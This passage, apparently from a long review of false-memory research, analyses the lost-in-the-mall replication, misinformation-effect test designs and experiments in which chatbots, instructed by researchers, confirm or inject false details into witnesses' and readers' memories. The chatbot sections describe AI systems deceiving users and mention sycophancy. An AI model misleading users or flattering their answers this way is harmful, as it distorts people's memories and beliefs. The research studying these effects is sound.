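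| Who counts | People | Share of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they remembered or believed the event | 81 | 66% |
| Coded as a full or partial memory | 43 | 35% |
| Coded as a memory and explicitly recalled getting lost | 22 | 18% |
| Coded as a memory, with no possibly real experience | 21 | 17% |
| Said they remembered the event | 17 | 14% |
| Coded as a full memory | 10 | 8% |
| Left after all of Andrews and Brewin's restrictions | 5 | 4% |

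The rate falls to near 4% only when a person has to pass every test. Each test will wrongly reject some people with a false memory, who may happen not to mention enough details or may also have got lost on another occasion. These errors add up and lower the rate, because a person rejected by one test stays out of the count even if they pass the others.

The 4% is also calculated inconsistently. A study that excludes people who may have had a real experience from the count of false memories should also exclude them from the total. Removing all 38 leaves 85 participants, and five out of 85 is 6%. The difference is small, but 6% is the better estimate under their own rules.

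Their concern about real experiences is still serious. If all 63 excluded people really had got lost as children, and relatives forget or never learn of one such episode in five, then about 16 of the remaining 123 would have got lost too, almost as many as said they remembered it. One in five is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often relatives are wrong.

Murphy and colleagues tried to estimate how many participants this affected by counting those who reported a memory at the written stage, still reported it at the end and kept to it after learning that the story was invented. They found three, and leaving them out lowers the rate only from 35% to 33%. But this test is too narrow, because it misses anyone who remembered a real experience of getting lost only after the written stage. Memories of the true events rose from 75% at that stage to 87% in the second interview, so people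 often recalled real events only after several attempts and could have recalled really getting lost just as late.

### Two replies

Loftus and four colleagues replied to the recount in *Still Lost in the Mall* (Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that people reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, using fragments of real experience, general knowledge and guesses. A false memory should therefore contain some true material, so finding some does not show that the whole memory is true. True memories also have gaps and errors, so a missing detail does not show that a person has no memory of the event.

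This is a good objection to automatically excluding everyone who once got lost. A child who got lost in one shop may later use the fear and the search for a parent to build a false memory of getting lost in another. Andrews and Brewin's own results fit this account, since people with a possibly real experience recalled more of the suggested details than the others did, though often in altered form. But the objection does not apply to participants who say that the real event was different from the suggested one, because they have remembered the real event accurately and rejected the false one.

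The argument also needs a limit, because if true content, missing details and speculation are all consistent with a false memory, it is hard to say what report would show that someone didn't have one. One way to set it would be to count core details in the true stories too. The figure of 1.47 would be unremarkable if people typically mentioned only one or two of six details from events they really remembered, but the recount would be much more damaging if they mentioned four or five.

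Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, criticised the choice of details. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary of their reply, none of the ten people with full memories mentioned being five years old, probably because people seldom state their age when they tell a childhood story. The six details also carry equal weight, so the name of the shop counts as much as getting lost. These points make the average of 1.47 less informative, but they do not explain why 21 people did not explicitly recall getting lost. Murphy and Greene also object that counting details ignores how participants judged their own memories. But in their own team's figures, only 17 people claimed to remember, so including those judgements would not restore the 35%.

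Both replies add that a low rate can still matter. Some of the same researchers had made this argument before. When Brewin and Andrews suggested that at most about 15% of people were susceptible, Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) answered in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that the true figure was higher, but that even 15% would be a serious problem. They are right that a low rate can matter, and even a few cases would prove that such false memories can occur. But this argument defends the original claim from 1995 and doesn't show that 35% is a better figure than 4%.

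Studies of less ordinary events are stronger evidence that false memories can be implanted. Drouin and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment in which researchers showed 20 people doctored photographs of themselves as children on a Viking ship ride. Eight came to report a clear or partial memory of the ride. A parent is much less likely to have forgotten a child's ride on a Viking ship than a child being briefly lost in a supermarket.

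The two sides also disagree about what laboratory rates imply for real accusations. Murphy and Greene argue that two short interviews exert less influence than months of therapy, so laboratory rates may understate the danger. Szojka and colleagues argue that the rates overstate it for child sexual abuse, because the experiment supplies a complete story on a trusted relative's authority, places it among true ones, and uses an event that is easy to imagine. In a 1999 study they cite, children were far more likely to accept a false story of getting lost in a mall than one about an enema. Neither argument yields a numerical estimate, and a rate from the mall experiment cannot be converted into a share of real allegations by adjusting it up or down.

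### How far the judges agreed

Researchers usually report inter-rater agreement as kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, then kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If two judges each picked 35 of 100 reports at random as containing a memory, they would agree on about 54.5 reports, mostly because both would often say "no memory". If they actually agree on 82, kappa is (0.82 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.60. That can sound worse than 82% raw agreement, but the judges still disagree on 18 reports, which is a lot when the whole finding is 35 memories.

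Murphy and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.60 for their coding into full, partial and no memory, even after extensive training. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Because the 35% combines full and partial memories, only disputes over whether there was any memory at all could change it. Partial memories made up 33 of the 43 memories counted. One of the two principal investigators settled every dispute. All the coders were authors who knew the hypotheses, although none coded their own interviews.

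Agreement between coders was no better in the recount. Szojka and colleagues report that Andrews and Brewin's lowest kappa was 0.49 and that their coders disagreed substantially on two of the six core details. Even when a vague judgement is split into smaller ones, which should make coding easier, a coder still has to decide whether "I think I was crying" is explicit or uncertain recall. Szojka and colleagues note that researchers generally want a kappa of at least 0.8, or sometimes 0.7, and complain that neither team drew attention to its low figures. The complaint is unfair to Murphy and colleagues, who listed their level of agreement among the study's limitations.

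Kappa can also compare the coders with the participants. Murphy and colleagues found a kappa of 0.46 between their coding and participants' own statements that they remembered, and only 0.23 when they added participants who merely believed. If they calculated both as simple yes-or-no comparisons, the published totals fit only one breakdown of the 43 coded memories:

- 17 people said that they remembered the event.
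- 19 said that they believed it had happened but did not remember it.
- 7 said that they neither remembered nor believed it.

On this reconstruction, everyone who claimed a memory was among the 43, so the coders missed none of them. The coders also did not simply treat belief as memory, because they put 45 of the 64 people who believed the event happened but did not claim to remember it in the "no memory" category. The disagreement is about 26 people who said they had no memory but whose statements the coders rated as showing some remembering. Andrews and Brewin plausibly suggest that a participant trying to decide whether the event is familiar may say things that sound like fragments of memory, then consider them together and conclude that they are not. The coders rated those fragments, whereas the participant's answer to the direct question gave the conclusion.

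Machine-assisted coding could make judgements more consistent, as Szojka and colleagues suggest, and it would let different laboratories apply the same standard. But a model trained on disputed human labels will learn whatever the human coders tended to do. Even if it reliably classed those 26 people as having false memories, the classification could still be wrong.

### A successful replication of an uncertain measure

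Szojka and colleagues give a "confident 'yes'" to the question of whether the original finding can be replicated. Using the same procedure and a similar rule for counting memories, researchers again found full or partial memories in a substantial minority of people. The larger sample also makes the estimated rate more precise, with a margin of error from roughly 27% to 44%.

In the 1995 study, the number of false memories stayed about the same from the written stage to the last interview, but in the Irish replication it more than doubled. Murphy and colleagues suspect that their interviewers encouraged more imagining, but this is difficult to check because the 1995 interview instructions are not available. They kept the names of the original coding categories but had to write most of the definitions themselves, so the two studies could have produced similar rates while counting somewhat different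 things.

As with Shaw and Porter's 70%, reproducing a count does not show that it is a count of memories, and the best count depends on its use. The 17 people who said they remembered are the best available estimate of how many felt they were remembering, though their yes-or-no answers reveal little about how vivid the experience was. Murphy and colleagues argue that people's own view of the event, whether a memory or only a belief, matters most for predicting what they will do. They cite research in which people who came to believe they had once had a good or bad experience with a food changed what they intended to eat, even without remembering the experience. On that view, the relevant figure is 81 people, or 66%, which is far above both disputed rates.

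The 66% doesn't measure gullibility, because someone who hears that their mother remembers them getting lost at age five has good reason to believe it. The belief was false in this experiment only because the researchers had lied about what the mother said.

### What remained after the debriefing

The Irish researchers also tested whether telling participants the truth undid the effect, and *Unringing the bell* reports the results. At the end of the second interview, the interviewer explained that the research team, not the relative, had invented the mall story, and described how memory can be distorted. The interviewer then explained the difference between believing and remembering and asked about each separately.

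| | Before debriefing | Just after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with answers | 123 | 118 | 101 |
| Said they remembered the event | 17 (14%) | 13 (11%) | 6 (6%) |
| Remembered or believed it | 81 (66%) | 17 (14%) | 12 (12%) |

Belief fell sharply within minutes of the debriefing, while most of the fall in memories came later. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event just after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it had happened. Three days later, six people remembered it, and four of them no longer believed it had happened. The other two seemed to think they had got lost on a different occasion, so their memories may have been partly true. Memories that people had rated as richer before the debriefing were more likely to persist after it.

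A principal investigator who had not interviewed anyone emailed the last survey, so that participants would feel less need to stay consistent with what they had told the interviewer. The survey also asked whether they had exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer, and about 17% said "probably" or "definitely" yes. The researchers stress that most people said no, but 17% is large compared with a false memory rate of 35%, and some of the responses coded as false memories may have been compliance.

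Every participant was debriefed, so some of the fading over three days might have happened anyway. But belief dropped so far and so quickly that the debriefing almost certainly caused the drop. Other results are less reassuring. *Unringing the bell* describes a German-led experiment from 2021 in which 56% of participants had false memories after highly suggestive interviews. The rate fell to 23% after the researchers explained how memory is reconstructed and how memories can come from photographs or family stories. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still remembered or accepted the false event.

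Researchers who use a chatbot to plant false details can adopt most of the Irish procedure, and they can use the saved conversation to show each participant which statements were false. Someone who did not run the session should also check the participant's beliefs and memories again some days later. Such checks have been rare in misinformation research. A review cited in *Unringing the bell* found that fewer than 1% of papers from 2016 to 2021 reported following up to see whether the debriefing had worked.

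A successful debriefing protects the volunteers in an experiment, but we can infer little from it about people whom a chatbot misleads in ordinary use. The Irish participants heard the truth from the team that had invented the story, in a careful conversation soon after the last interview. A user who picks up a false detail from a chatbot may never learn that it was false, or may hear the correction from a source they trust less than the chatbot.

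## Recognition tests after misleading information

Participants in misinformation experiments usually just choose an answer, which avoids disputes over transcripts. Researchers have instead argued about why people choose the wrong answer.

Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues published an influential early version in 1978. People saw slides of a traffic accident that included a yield sign, and a later question mentioned a stop sign instead. They then chose between the original item and the suggested one, a procedure later called the standard test. Misled people chose the original less often than people who had not been misled. *Effects of Instructions and Delay of Recall on Memory* (Gamble, 1999) recounts that Loftus and her colleagues took this to mean that the suggestion had replaced the original memory. This contradicted textbooks of the time, which taught that stored memories are permanent.

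### Why a lower score need not mean a changed memory

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test could not support this conclusion. Their own slides showed a maintenance man stealing from an office and hiding a calculator under a tool in his toolbox. A participant might see a hammer, for example, and then read an account that called it a screwdriver.

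Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer, and the rest never noticed or have forgotten it. People in the control condition read only about "a tool". The 40% who remember choose the hammer, and half of the other 60% choose it by guessing, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

In the misled group, 40% again remember the hammer and choose it. Half of the others, 30% of the group, recall reading about a screwdriver and choose that. The remaining 30% guess, and half of them are right, so the group scores 40 + 15 = 55%. The suggestion has lowered the score by 15 points without damaging anyone's memory.

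Some people who remember the hammer may still choose the screwdriver, because they trust the account more than their own memory or want to give the answer they think the experimenter expects. If a quarter of them did so, the score would drop to 45%, again without the account having impaired anyone's memory.

McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore devised the modified test, which offers the original item and a new one, such as a hammer and a wrench. Someone who recalls reading about a screwdriver cannot choose it and has to guess. Under the same assumptions, both groups would score 70%. If misled people still did worse, that would mean the suggestion had made the hammer harder to remember. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no reliable difference between the groups and concluded that there was no need to assume any damage to memory.

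### Whether the modified test could have found a loss

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The Fate of Memory* that the modified test might be too insensitive to detect the effect. With the same invented figures, if the suggestion made a quarter of those who remembered the hammer forget it, 30% of the misled group would still remember it and 70% would guess, for a score of 65%. Memory would fall by ten percentage points but the score by only five, because half of the people who had forgotten would guess correctly. Researchers would need nearly 1,400 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

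Later results partly support this reply. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, cite a 1994 meta-analysis that found a small but reliable effect even on the modified test. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, report that several experiments found the effect when the original details were easy to notice and the test came three to seven days after the event. Experiments with details at the edge of the picture and a test within half an hour had generally found no effect.

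The modified test may also undo some of the interference it is supposed to detect. A witness who thinks of the screwdriver may report it and stop searching her memory. If the screwdriver is not an option, she has to keep searching and may then find the hammer. In a 1989 experiment that Belli and colleagues cite, misled people took longer than controls to choose the original item on the modified test, which is consistent with a longer search.

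### Separate questions about each item

Robert Belli tried a different test in 1989. He asked each person whether they had seen the original item or whether they had seen a new one, but never both. If the original was a hammer and the new item was a wrench, a misled person who has forgotten the hammer but recalls reading about a screwdriver will tend to say no to either question. If that were the suggestion's only effect, "yes" answers to the two questions should fall by about the same amount.

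Misled people were better than controls at rejecting the new item, but they also said yes to the original less often, and that drop was too large for the improvement on the new item to explain. Belli estimated that 32.6% of answers in the control condition were correct because of an actual memory, compared with 26% in the misled condition, which implies that a fifth of the memories were lost. Some of them may not have been, because a person who remembers the hammer but defers to the written account will also say no to the hammer, and the calculation counts her as having forgotten it.

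Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked each person separately whether they had seen the original item, the suggested item and a new item. Misled people said yes to the suggested item more often than to the original, and they were confident in those answers. Tversky and Tuchin took their results as evidence against the claim that misleading information does nothing to the original memory. But the man people had seen had only one tool, so anyone who accepted the suggested screwdriver had a reason to deny seeing the original hammer.

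In *Misinformation and Memory*, their reply to both studies, Loftus and Hoffman (1989) largely gave up the idea that one mechanism explains every error. In their example, Mike sees a robber take a hammer, hears another customer, Maria, mention a screwdriver, and later tells the police it was a screwdriver. He may never have noticed the hammer and may just be repeating what he heard. He may remember both tools but trust Maria's memory more than his own. He may be guessing, or her remark may have weakened his memory of the hammer.

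They judged that in typical experiments acceptance of the suggestion plays the major role, damage to memory some role, and pure guessing little or none. Their evidence against guessing was an experiment in which misled participants who chose the suggested item were confident and gave the fastest answers of all. The mix of causes also depends on timing. If months pass between Maria's remark and the police interview, Mike is probably guessing, but if they pass between the robbery and her remark, he is probably accepting what she told him.

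Loftus and Hoffman argued that acceptance deserves study in its own right, as the creation of new memories. But only some people who accept a suggestion form a new memory. Mike may have a false memory if he never noticed the hammer and comes to think he saw a screwdriver, but if he trusts Maria and knows he is relying on her, he has only a false belief. The speed and confidence of his answer can't distinguish the two cases, because people can be quick and confident about something they know they only heard.

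### Asking for both details

Belli and colleagues looked for loss of memory with a test that gave people no reason to leave out the original item. They showed 72 students McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides and then a written account that was wrong about two of four critical items. Before the test, they told the students that the account contained some inconsistent information. They asked the students to write down, for each object, both the detail they had seen and the one they had read, if they remembered both, without worrying about which was which.

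The students recalled the original detail for 36.8% of the misled items and 47.2% of the control items. In a quarter of the misled cases they wrote down both versions, so a suggestion can exist in memory alongside the original.

A difference in guessing could explain part of the ten-point gap. Students who remembered no original detail could still write down the suggested one for a misled item, but for a control item they could only guess or leave it blank. To measure the effect of guessing, the researchers gave the test to 36 other students whose slides did not show the critical details. Their guesses would have been correct 7.8% of the time for control items and 2.8% for misled items, which accounts for about half of the gap. When the researchers dropped two items whose answers people often guessed ("Coke" and "hammer") and two that hardly anyone recalled, the difference in guessing disappeared,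 but recall was still 49.0% for control items and 36.5% for misled items. Dropping items after seeing the answers is a weak check, but recall of the original details was also poorer for misled items in their three later experiments.

These results are fairly good evidence that misleading information can make an original detail harder to recall, but not that it erases the detail. Belli and colleagues count a memory as impaired if it has been altered or has become less accessible, and researchers cannot distinguish the two with a recall test.

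### Asking where the detail came from

A person who answers yes to "Did you see a screwdriver?" may be responding only to a feeling that a screwdriver came up. Recalling where a detail came from takes more attention than judging whether it is familiar, and a yes-or-no question does little to encourage that effort. In source-monitoring tests, participants say whether each item was in the slides, the text, both or neither.

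Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson used this method in 1989 and found that offering source options instead of "yes" and "no" removed the misinformation effect. Many errors on the yes-or-no version therefore came from people who could have identified the source if asked. The finding may not hold for witnesses who testify long afterwards, because Lindsay and Johnson presented the misleading text immediately after the event. *And that's the way it was* describes a replication that added a week's delay for this reason. Blank and Launay note that in other experiments, people taking source-monitoring tests often still claimed to have seen the suggested detail in the original event.

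A source error doesn't imply that the original memory was impaired. If Mike never noticed the hammer and later thinks he saw a screwdriver, he has confused the source, but he never had a memory of the hammer.

### Telling participants that the account was wrong

In Lindsay's 1990 experiment, compliance and source confusion led to opposite answers. Just before a recall test, he told participants that the account they had heard after the slides contained no correct answers to the test questions. Participants who remembered that "screwdriver" came from the account now had a reason to leave it out, even if they wanted to please the experimenter. Those who mistakenly remembered it from the slides might still report it.

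According to Gamble, Lindsay created two conditions. In one, the sources were hard to tell apart. Participants saw the slides narrated by a woman's voice, then heard the same voice give the misleading account while they sat at the same desks in the same dark room. They took the test two days later. In the other condition, participants saw the slides and returned two days later to hear a man's voice give the misleading account while they stood beside their desks in a lit room. They took the test in that second session.

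Participants in the hard condition reported the suggested details as part of the slides significantly more often than those in the easy condition. If participants had simply accepted the suggestions, the opposite would be more likely, if anything, because those in the easy condition had heard the suggestions only a short time before and should have remembered them better. The most plausible explanation is that many participants in the hard condition had lost track of where the details came from.

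The comparison does not show which change helped people most, because the voice, room, posture and timing all changed together. It also does not show whether participants pictured a screwdriver in the toolbox or only found the word familiar and inferred that it had come from the slides.

### How much warnings help

Lindsay's instruction is an unusually strong warning. Other researchers tell people only that the account may contain mistakes, or that it does. A few identify the false detail. Blank and Launay pooled 25 studies in which researchers warned people after the misinformation and immediately before the test. A warning that late cannot affect how people took in the original event or the false details, so it can only change what they retrieve or choose to report.

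Each effect was measured as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer among controls divided by the odds among misled people. If 80% of controls answer correctly, their odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If 60% of misled people answer correctly, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is then 4 / 1.5 = 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

| Outcome | Comparisons | No warning | Warning |
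|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer memory for the original detail | 19 | 3.40 | 1.47 |
| Reporting the suggested detail | 43 | 4.84 | 2.10 |

If controls score 70%, the ratios in the top row mean that misled people get about 41% correct without a warning and 61% with one. Warnings barely lowered performance on control items, so warned people had not simply become more reluctant to answer.

Blank and Launay say that warnings reduced both effects to 43% of their original size. They calculated this by dividing the odds ratio with a warning by the odds ratio without one. This method understates the benefit because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. Even a warning that eliminated the effect in the top row would appear to leave 29% of it. On the logarithmic scale they used for their statistical tests, warnings left about 31% of the effect on original memory and 47% of the effect on reporting the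 suggestion.

More specific warnings did not work reliably better than vague ones. The clearest advantage was for "enlightenment," in which researchers explain why they planted the false information, as they would in a debriefing. Only three of the 25 studies used it, so its advantage could partly reflect other features of those studies.

The recovery after a warning is evidence that many original memories survived, since a witness who had lost the memory of the hammer could not recall it just from being told that the screwdriver was wrong. This inference fails for a two-choice standard test, where a person who learns that "screwdriver" is wrong can choose the hammer by elimination, but few of the pooled results came from such tests. The errors that remain after a warning are harder to interpret because they may reflect source confusion, lost memories or participants who did not believe the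 warning.

Police can seldom use the stronger warnings because they usually don't know which of a witness's sources was wrong. Spearing, Mah and colleagues make this point in *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, which tests instructions that would be practical with real witnesses.

### A general readiness to say yes

Yes-or-no tests are also subject to response bias. Some people say yes more readily than others regardless of what they remember, and a friendly interviewer or a series of leading questions might make anyone more willing to say yes. This increases false alarms, which are "yes" answers about things that were not there.

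Signal detection theory offers a simple model of a recognition test. Each item feels familiar to some degree, and the person says yes if the feeling is stronger than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and familiarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1.5 for details people saw and 0 for details they did not see. The test asks about the suggested details (the critical items) and about control items, which are equally plausible false details that nobody mentioned.

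Now compare two ways in which an interview could change the answers. It might lower the threshold for everything from 1 to 0.5. Or it might leave the threshold alone and raise the average familiarity of the critical items from 0 to 0.5. The model gives these rates of "yes" answers:

| | Details seen | Critical items | Control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading interview | 69% | 16% | 16% |
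| Lower threshold for everything | 84% | 31% | 31% |
| Critical items more familiar | 69% | 31% | 16% |

Researchers who reported only the critical items would find that false alarms rose from 16% to 31% in either case, and might conclude that the interview had planted false memories. The control items show whether the interview had an effect specific to the details it mentioned, because false alarms on them rise just as much when only the threshold moves.

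The usual measure of how well people distinguish real details from false ones is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Lowering the threshold leaves *d′* at 1.5 for both critical and control false items. When only the critical items become more familiar, *d′* falls to 1.0 for them but stays at 1.5 for the control items.

If both changes happen together, the model gives 50% for critical items and 31% for control items. Subtracting the control rate then suggests an effect of 19 points, compared with 15 when the threshold did not move, even though the suggestion added 0.5 of familiarity in both cases. Comparing the *z* values is therefore safer than comparing the raw percentages.

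The comparison also depends on well-matched items. If the getaway vehicle is a car in the critical item and a tractor in the control item, people will say yes to the car more often even without any suggestion. Belli and colleagues therefore rotated the items, so that a hammer, a screwdriver and a wrench each served equally often as the original, the suggested and the control item.

Even perfect control items only rule out a general shift. A person who says yes to the screwdriver because she trusts the account will say yes to that item and not to the controls, exactly as if she remembered seeing it. Separating these explanations requires the other tests:

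| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | Misled people choose the original less often | Acceptance, source confusion or loss of the original memory |
| Source question or warning | False reports fall | Acceptance or a hasty source judgement, for the reports that disappear |
| Lindsay's instruction that the account was wrong | False reports continue at a higher rate than for control items | Source confusion |
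| Modified test, or recall of both details | Misled people still do worse on the original, after allowing for guessing | Loss of the original memory, or of access to it |

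## Experiments in which an AI system supplies the false detail

In most misinformation experiments, everyone in the misled group reads the same false account, but a chatbot can also respond to what each witness says. This line of research began in 2024 with the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, and much of the later evidence comes from the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

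### The robbery experiment

The researchers recruited 200 people online and told them that the study was about what happens when people view footage of a crime. Everyone watched the silent video, which lasts two and a half minutes, and then played Pac-Man for the same length of time. Chance assigned them to four groups of 50:

- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The form group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form. Five of the questions were misleading.
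- The scripted-chatbot group typed answers to the same questions, and the chatbot moved on without comment.
- The GPT-4 group did the same, but OpenAI's GPT-4 model commented on each answer.

One of the misleading questions was whether the robber had tried to steal anything more after putting the cash into a backpack, when in fact he had not put it in one.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to assess each answer in up to 60 words. It was to confirm correct answers to 20 of the questions, and answers that matched the false version on the five misleading ones, with a phrase such as "in line with the evidence". It might describe any other answer as "not consistent with what most people said". The chatbot therefore disputed correct answers to the misleading questions, but its feedback on the other 20 was accurate, which gave viewers some reason to trust it.

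Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. That explanation fits poorly, because when a viewer doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot cited records to contradict the viewer.

After another short game, all four groups answered 25 new questions, five of them critical, on the seven-point scale. Answers above 4 counted as false memories. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the same questions again. The last two columns below show rates after subtracting the control group's rate.

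| Group | First test | One week later | Excess, first test | Excess, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

### Answers and people

These percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The share of people who accepted at least one false detail was much higher, and limits on that share can be calculated from the published figures.

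The 50 people in the GPT-4 group gave 91 false answers between them. Together with the published standard deviation of 1.24, that total implies that at least 36 of them (72%) gave one or more false answers. Nineteen people could have given all 91 by accepting almost everything, but the many zeros and fives would then have produced a larger standard deviation. By the same calculation, between 35 and 45 people in the form group and between 14 and 21 in the control group gave at least one false answer.

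Counting people also changes the comparison between the chatbot and the form. The form's five misleading questions led at least 35 of 50 people to accept something false. The GPT-4 chatbot may have misled more people than the form did, or about as many people on more details each, and the difference matters for deciding how to interview witnesses. Chan and colleagues have published their raw data, so anyone could make the exact count.

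Their measure of confidence has a related problem. They report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the GPT-4 group as in the control group. They scored confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer, so every answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1. Yet the control group averaged 0.475, which is possible only if the average includes zeros for people who had no false memories. A group with more false memories has fewer zeros, so part of the doubling reflects the number of false memories rather than confidence in them. The control group may have been just as confident in the few false memories they had.

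### A baseline that rose

Chan and colleagues report that the false memories induced by the GPT-4 chatbot "remained constant" over the week, and they suggest that such memories may be unusually stable. The chatbot group's rate stayed level, but the control group's rate almost doubled, so the difference between the groups fell from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points and the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

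The chatbot's lead over the form fell by about half, from 14.8 points to 7.6. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered predictions that the chatbot would produce more false memories than the form and more than the scripted chatbot. Both predictions held on the first test. After a week, only the chatbot's difference from the control group was still statistically reliable. With groups of this size, that difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 26 points.

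The control viewers had probably forgotten some of the video and were guessing more. They had also taken the first test, which asked about a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. Nobody had mentioned these to them before. A week later, a viewer might find the tattoo familiar from the test and think it had been in the video. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused the video with suggestions from the intervention or with their own imagination, but the control group had received no intervention, so any suggestion more likely came from the test.

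The false-memory rate in the GPT-4 group could have stayed level for at least three reasons. The false memories may have lasted. The chatbot's influence may have faded while new errors from forgetting and from the first test roughly offset the decline. Or most people who would ever accept these details may have done so on the first day, which left less room for a rise. A constant total also doesn't show that the errors stayed the same, since one viewer may have stopped falsely remembering the car while another started falsely remembering the tattoo.

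A fifth group that saw the video and took its only test a week later would have shown how much forgetting alone contributes. Giving each person matched control items also helps, because forgetting affects those too. *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, a study without AI, did this and found that the odds of a correct answer on a recognition test were 2.39 times as high for control details as for misled ones. In the robbery experiment, "yes" was the false answer to all five critical questions, so a general tendency to say yes would also have raised the score.

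### The chatbot and its feedback

The scripted chatbot asked the same questions as the form. The only differences were that participants saw a chat window and were told that an AI police chatbot was asking. The scripted chatbot's rate was 5.2 points higher on the first test, a difference that chance could easily produce. This comparison therefore gives little evidence that a chat format by itself misleads people.

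The false-memory rate was 9.6 points higher with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the scripted one, and this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the feedback. But the feedback told viewers whether they were right, repeated the false detail, often elaborated on it, and appealed to evidence or to other witnesses. Any of these might raise the rate without a language model. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which a human interviewer's confirming feedback increased false memories. Elizabeth Loftus, a co-author of the robbery study, said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them".

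*The history of an idea*, a review of the field by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), describes a 1996 experiment in which people watched a film of a burglary and then encountered the same misinformation either once or three times. Those who encountered it three times were clearly more likely to accept it. In the robbery experiment, the form mentioned the car once before the test, while the GPT-4 chatbot could mention it again in its comment.

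Two inexpensive conditions would have separated these explanations. One is a form that displays a fixed sentence after each answer, such as "Correct, the camera probably recorded the robbers' car." If this form had produced as many false memories as GPT-4 did, the language model would have added nothing beyond the feedback. The other is a human interviewer who gives the same comments. Without that comparison, the experiment supports the claim that a chatbot that gives misleading feedback does more harm than a form that gives none, at least on the same day, but it provides no evidence that the chatbot does more harm than a person who gives the same feedback.

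The experiment also didn't ask viewers where they had learned about the car. If it had offered the options "video", "interview", "both" and "neither", a viewer who trusted the supposed records could have chosen "interview" to show that she knew about the car only from the chatbot. Viewers who still chose "video" would be much more likely to have false memories.

*Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (Xie, 2026) reanalyses a mock-jury experiment in which 275 people considered an alleged sexual assault and then deliberated with two computer-controlled jurors, whose script included misinformation. The original researchers asked participants which details came from the trial. They also collected ratings of the defendant's guilt and the complainant's credibility before and after the deliberation. Misinformation that favoured the prosecution affected memory for the source of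 details more clearly than it affected the ratings. People could wrongly remember a detail as coming from the trial without changing their view of the case, so a study that measured only verdicts might have found no effect.

### False points in a chat about an article

The MIT group's next chatbot experiment had better comparisons. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five groups. One group did nothing further. The other four read an honest AI summary of the article, read a misleading one, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading one.

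Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the articles concerned elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. Each group had 36 people, 12 for each article. The model was GPT-4o. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones. Participants then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 15 questions about whether a given point had appeared in the original article. Ten questions concerned real points and five concerned the misinformation.

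The honest chatbot is the most useful addition because discussing an article for several minutes could itself blur someone's memory of it. Both chatbots would have that effect, so any difference between their results must come from what they told people. The "unsure" option also removes some guesses that a forced choice would count as false memories.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The evidence on the misleading summary is less clear. The paper's abstract states that the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the rate was only slightly higher than in the control and honest groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Both can be true if the abstract describes an increase that was not statistically reliable.

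An anonymous blog post about the paper, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the rate for the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times the control rate. This ratio is hard to interpret without the control rate itself, since it could describe a rise from 5% to about 15% or from 25% to 73%.

The post also reproduces part of a misleading conversation. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. The participant has to think about the rumour to answer, but isn't asked to check whether it is true.

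The test asked whether the point had appeared in the article, so it was something like a source question. A participant who remembered the rumour as the chatbot's own remark should have answered "no". But because the chatbot was there to discuss the article, some people may have inferred that anything it mentioned must have been in the text. They could have made that mistake without any memory of reading the claim. An "only in the conversation" answer option would have caught some of these cases.

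The results for confidence differ from those of the robbery experiment. According to Hedrih, people who talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups, and their overall confidence was the lowest of the four groups that used AI. The results may differ because the GPT-4 police chatbot praised people for their answers, whereas this one only added false material, which may have left people unsure what they had read. The two experiments do not show that chatbots generally make people more certain of false memories.

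The chatbot also had more chances than the summary to repeat a point and connect it to something the participant had written. The experiment therefore compares two ways of delivering misinformation as people might encounter them, but it doesn't show which feature of the conversation was responsible. It also tested people only once, soon afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the errors last.

### Edited pictures

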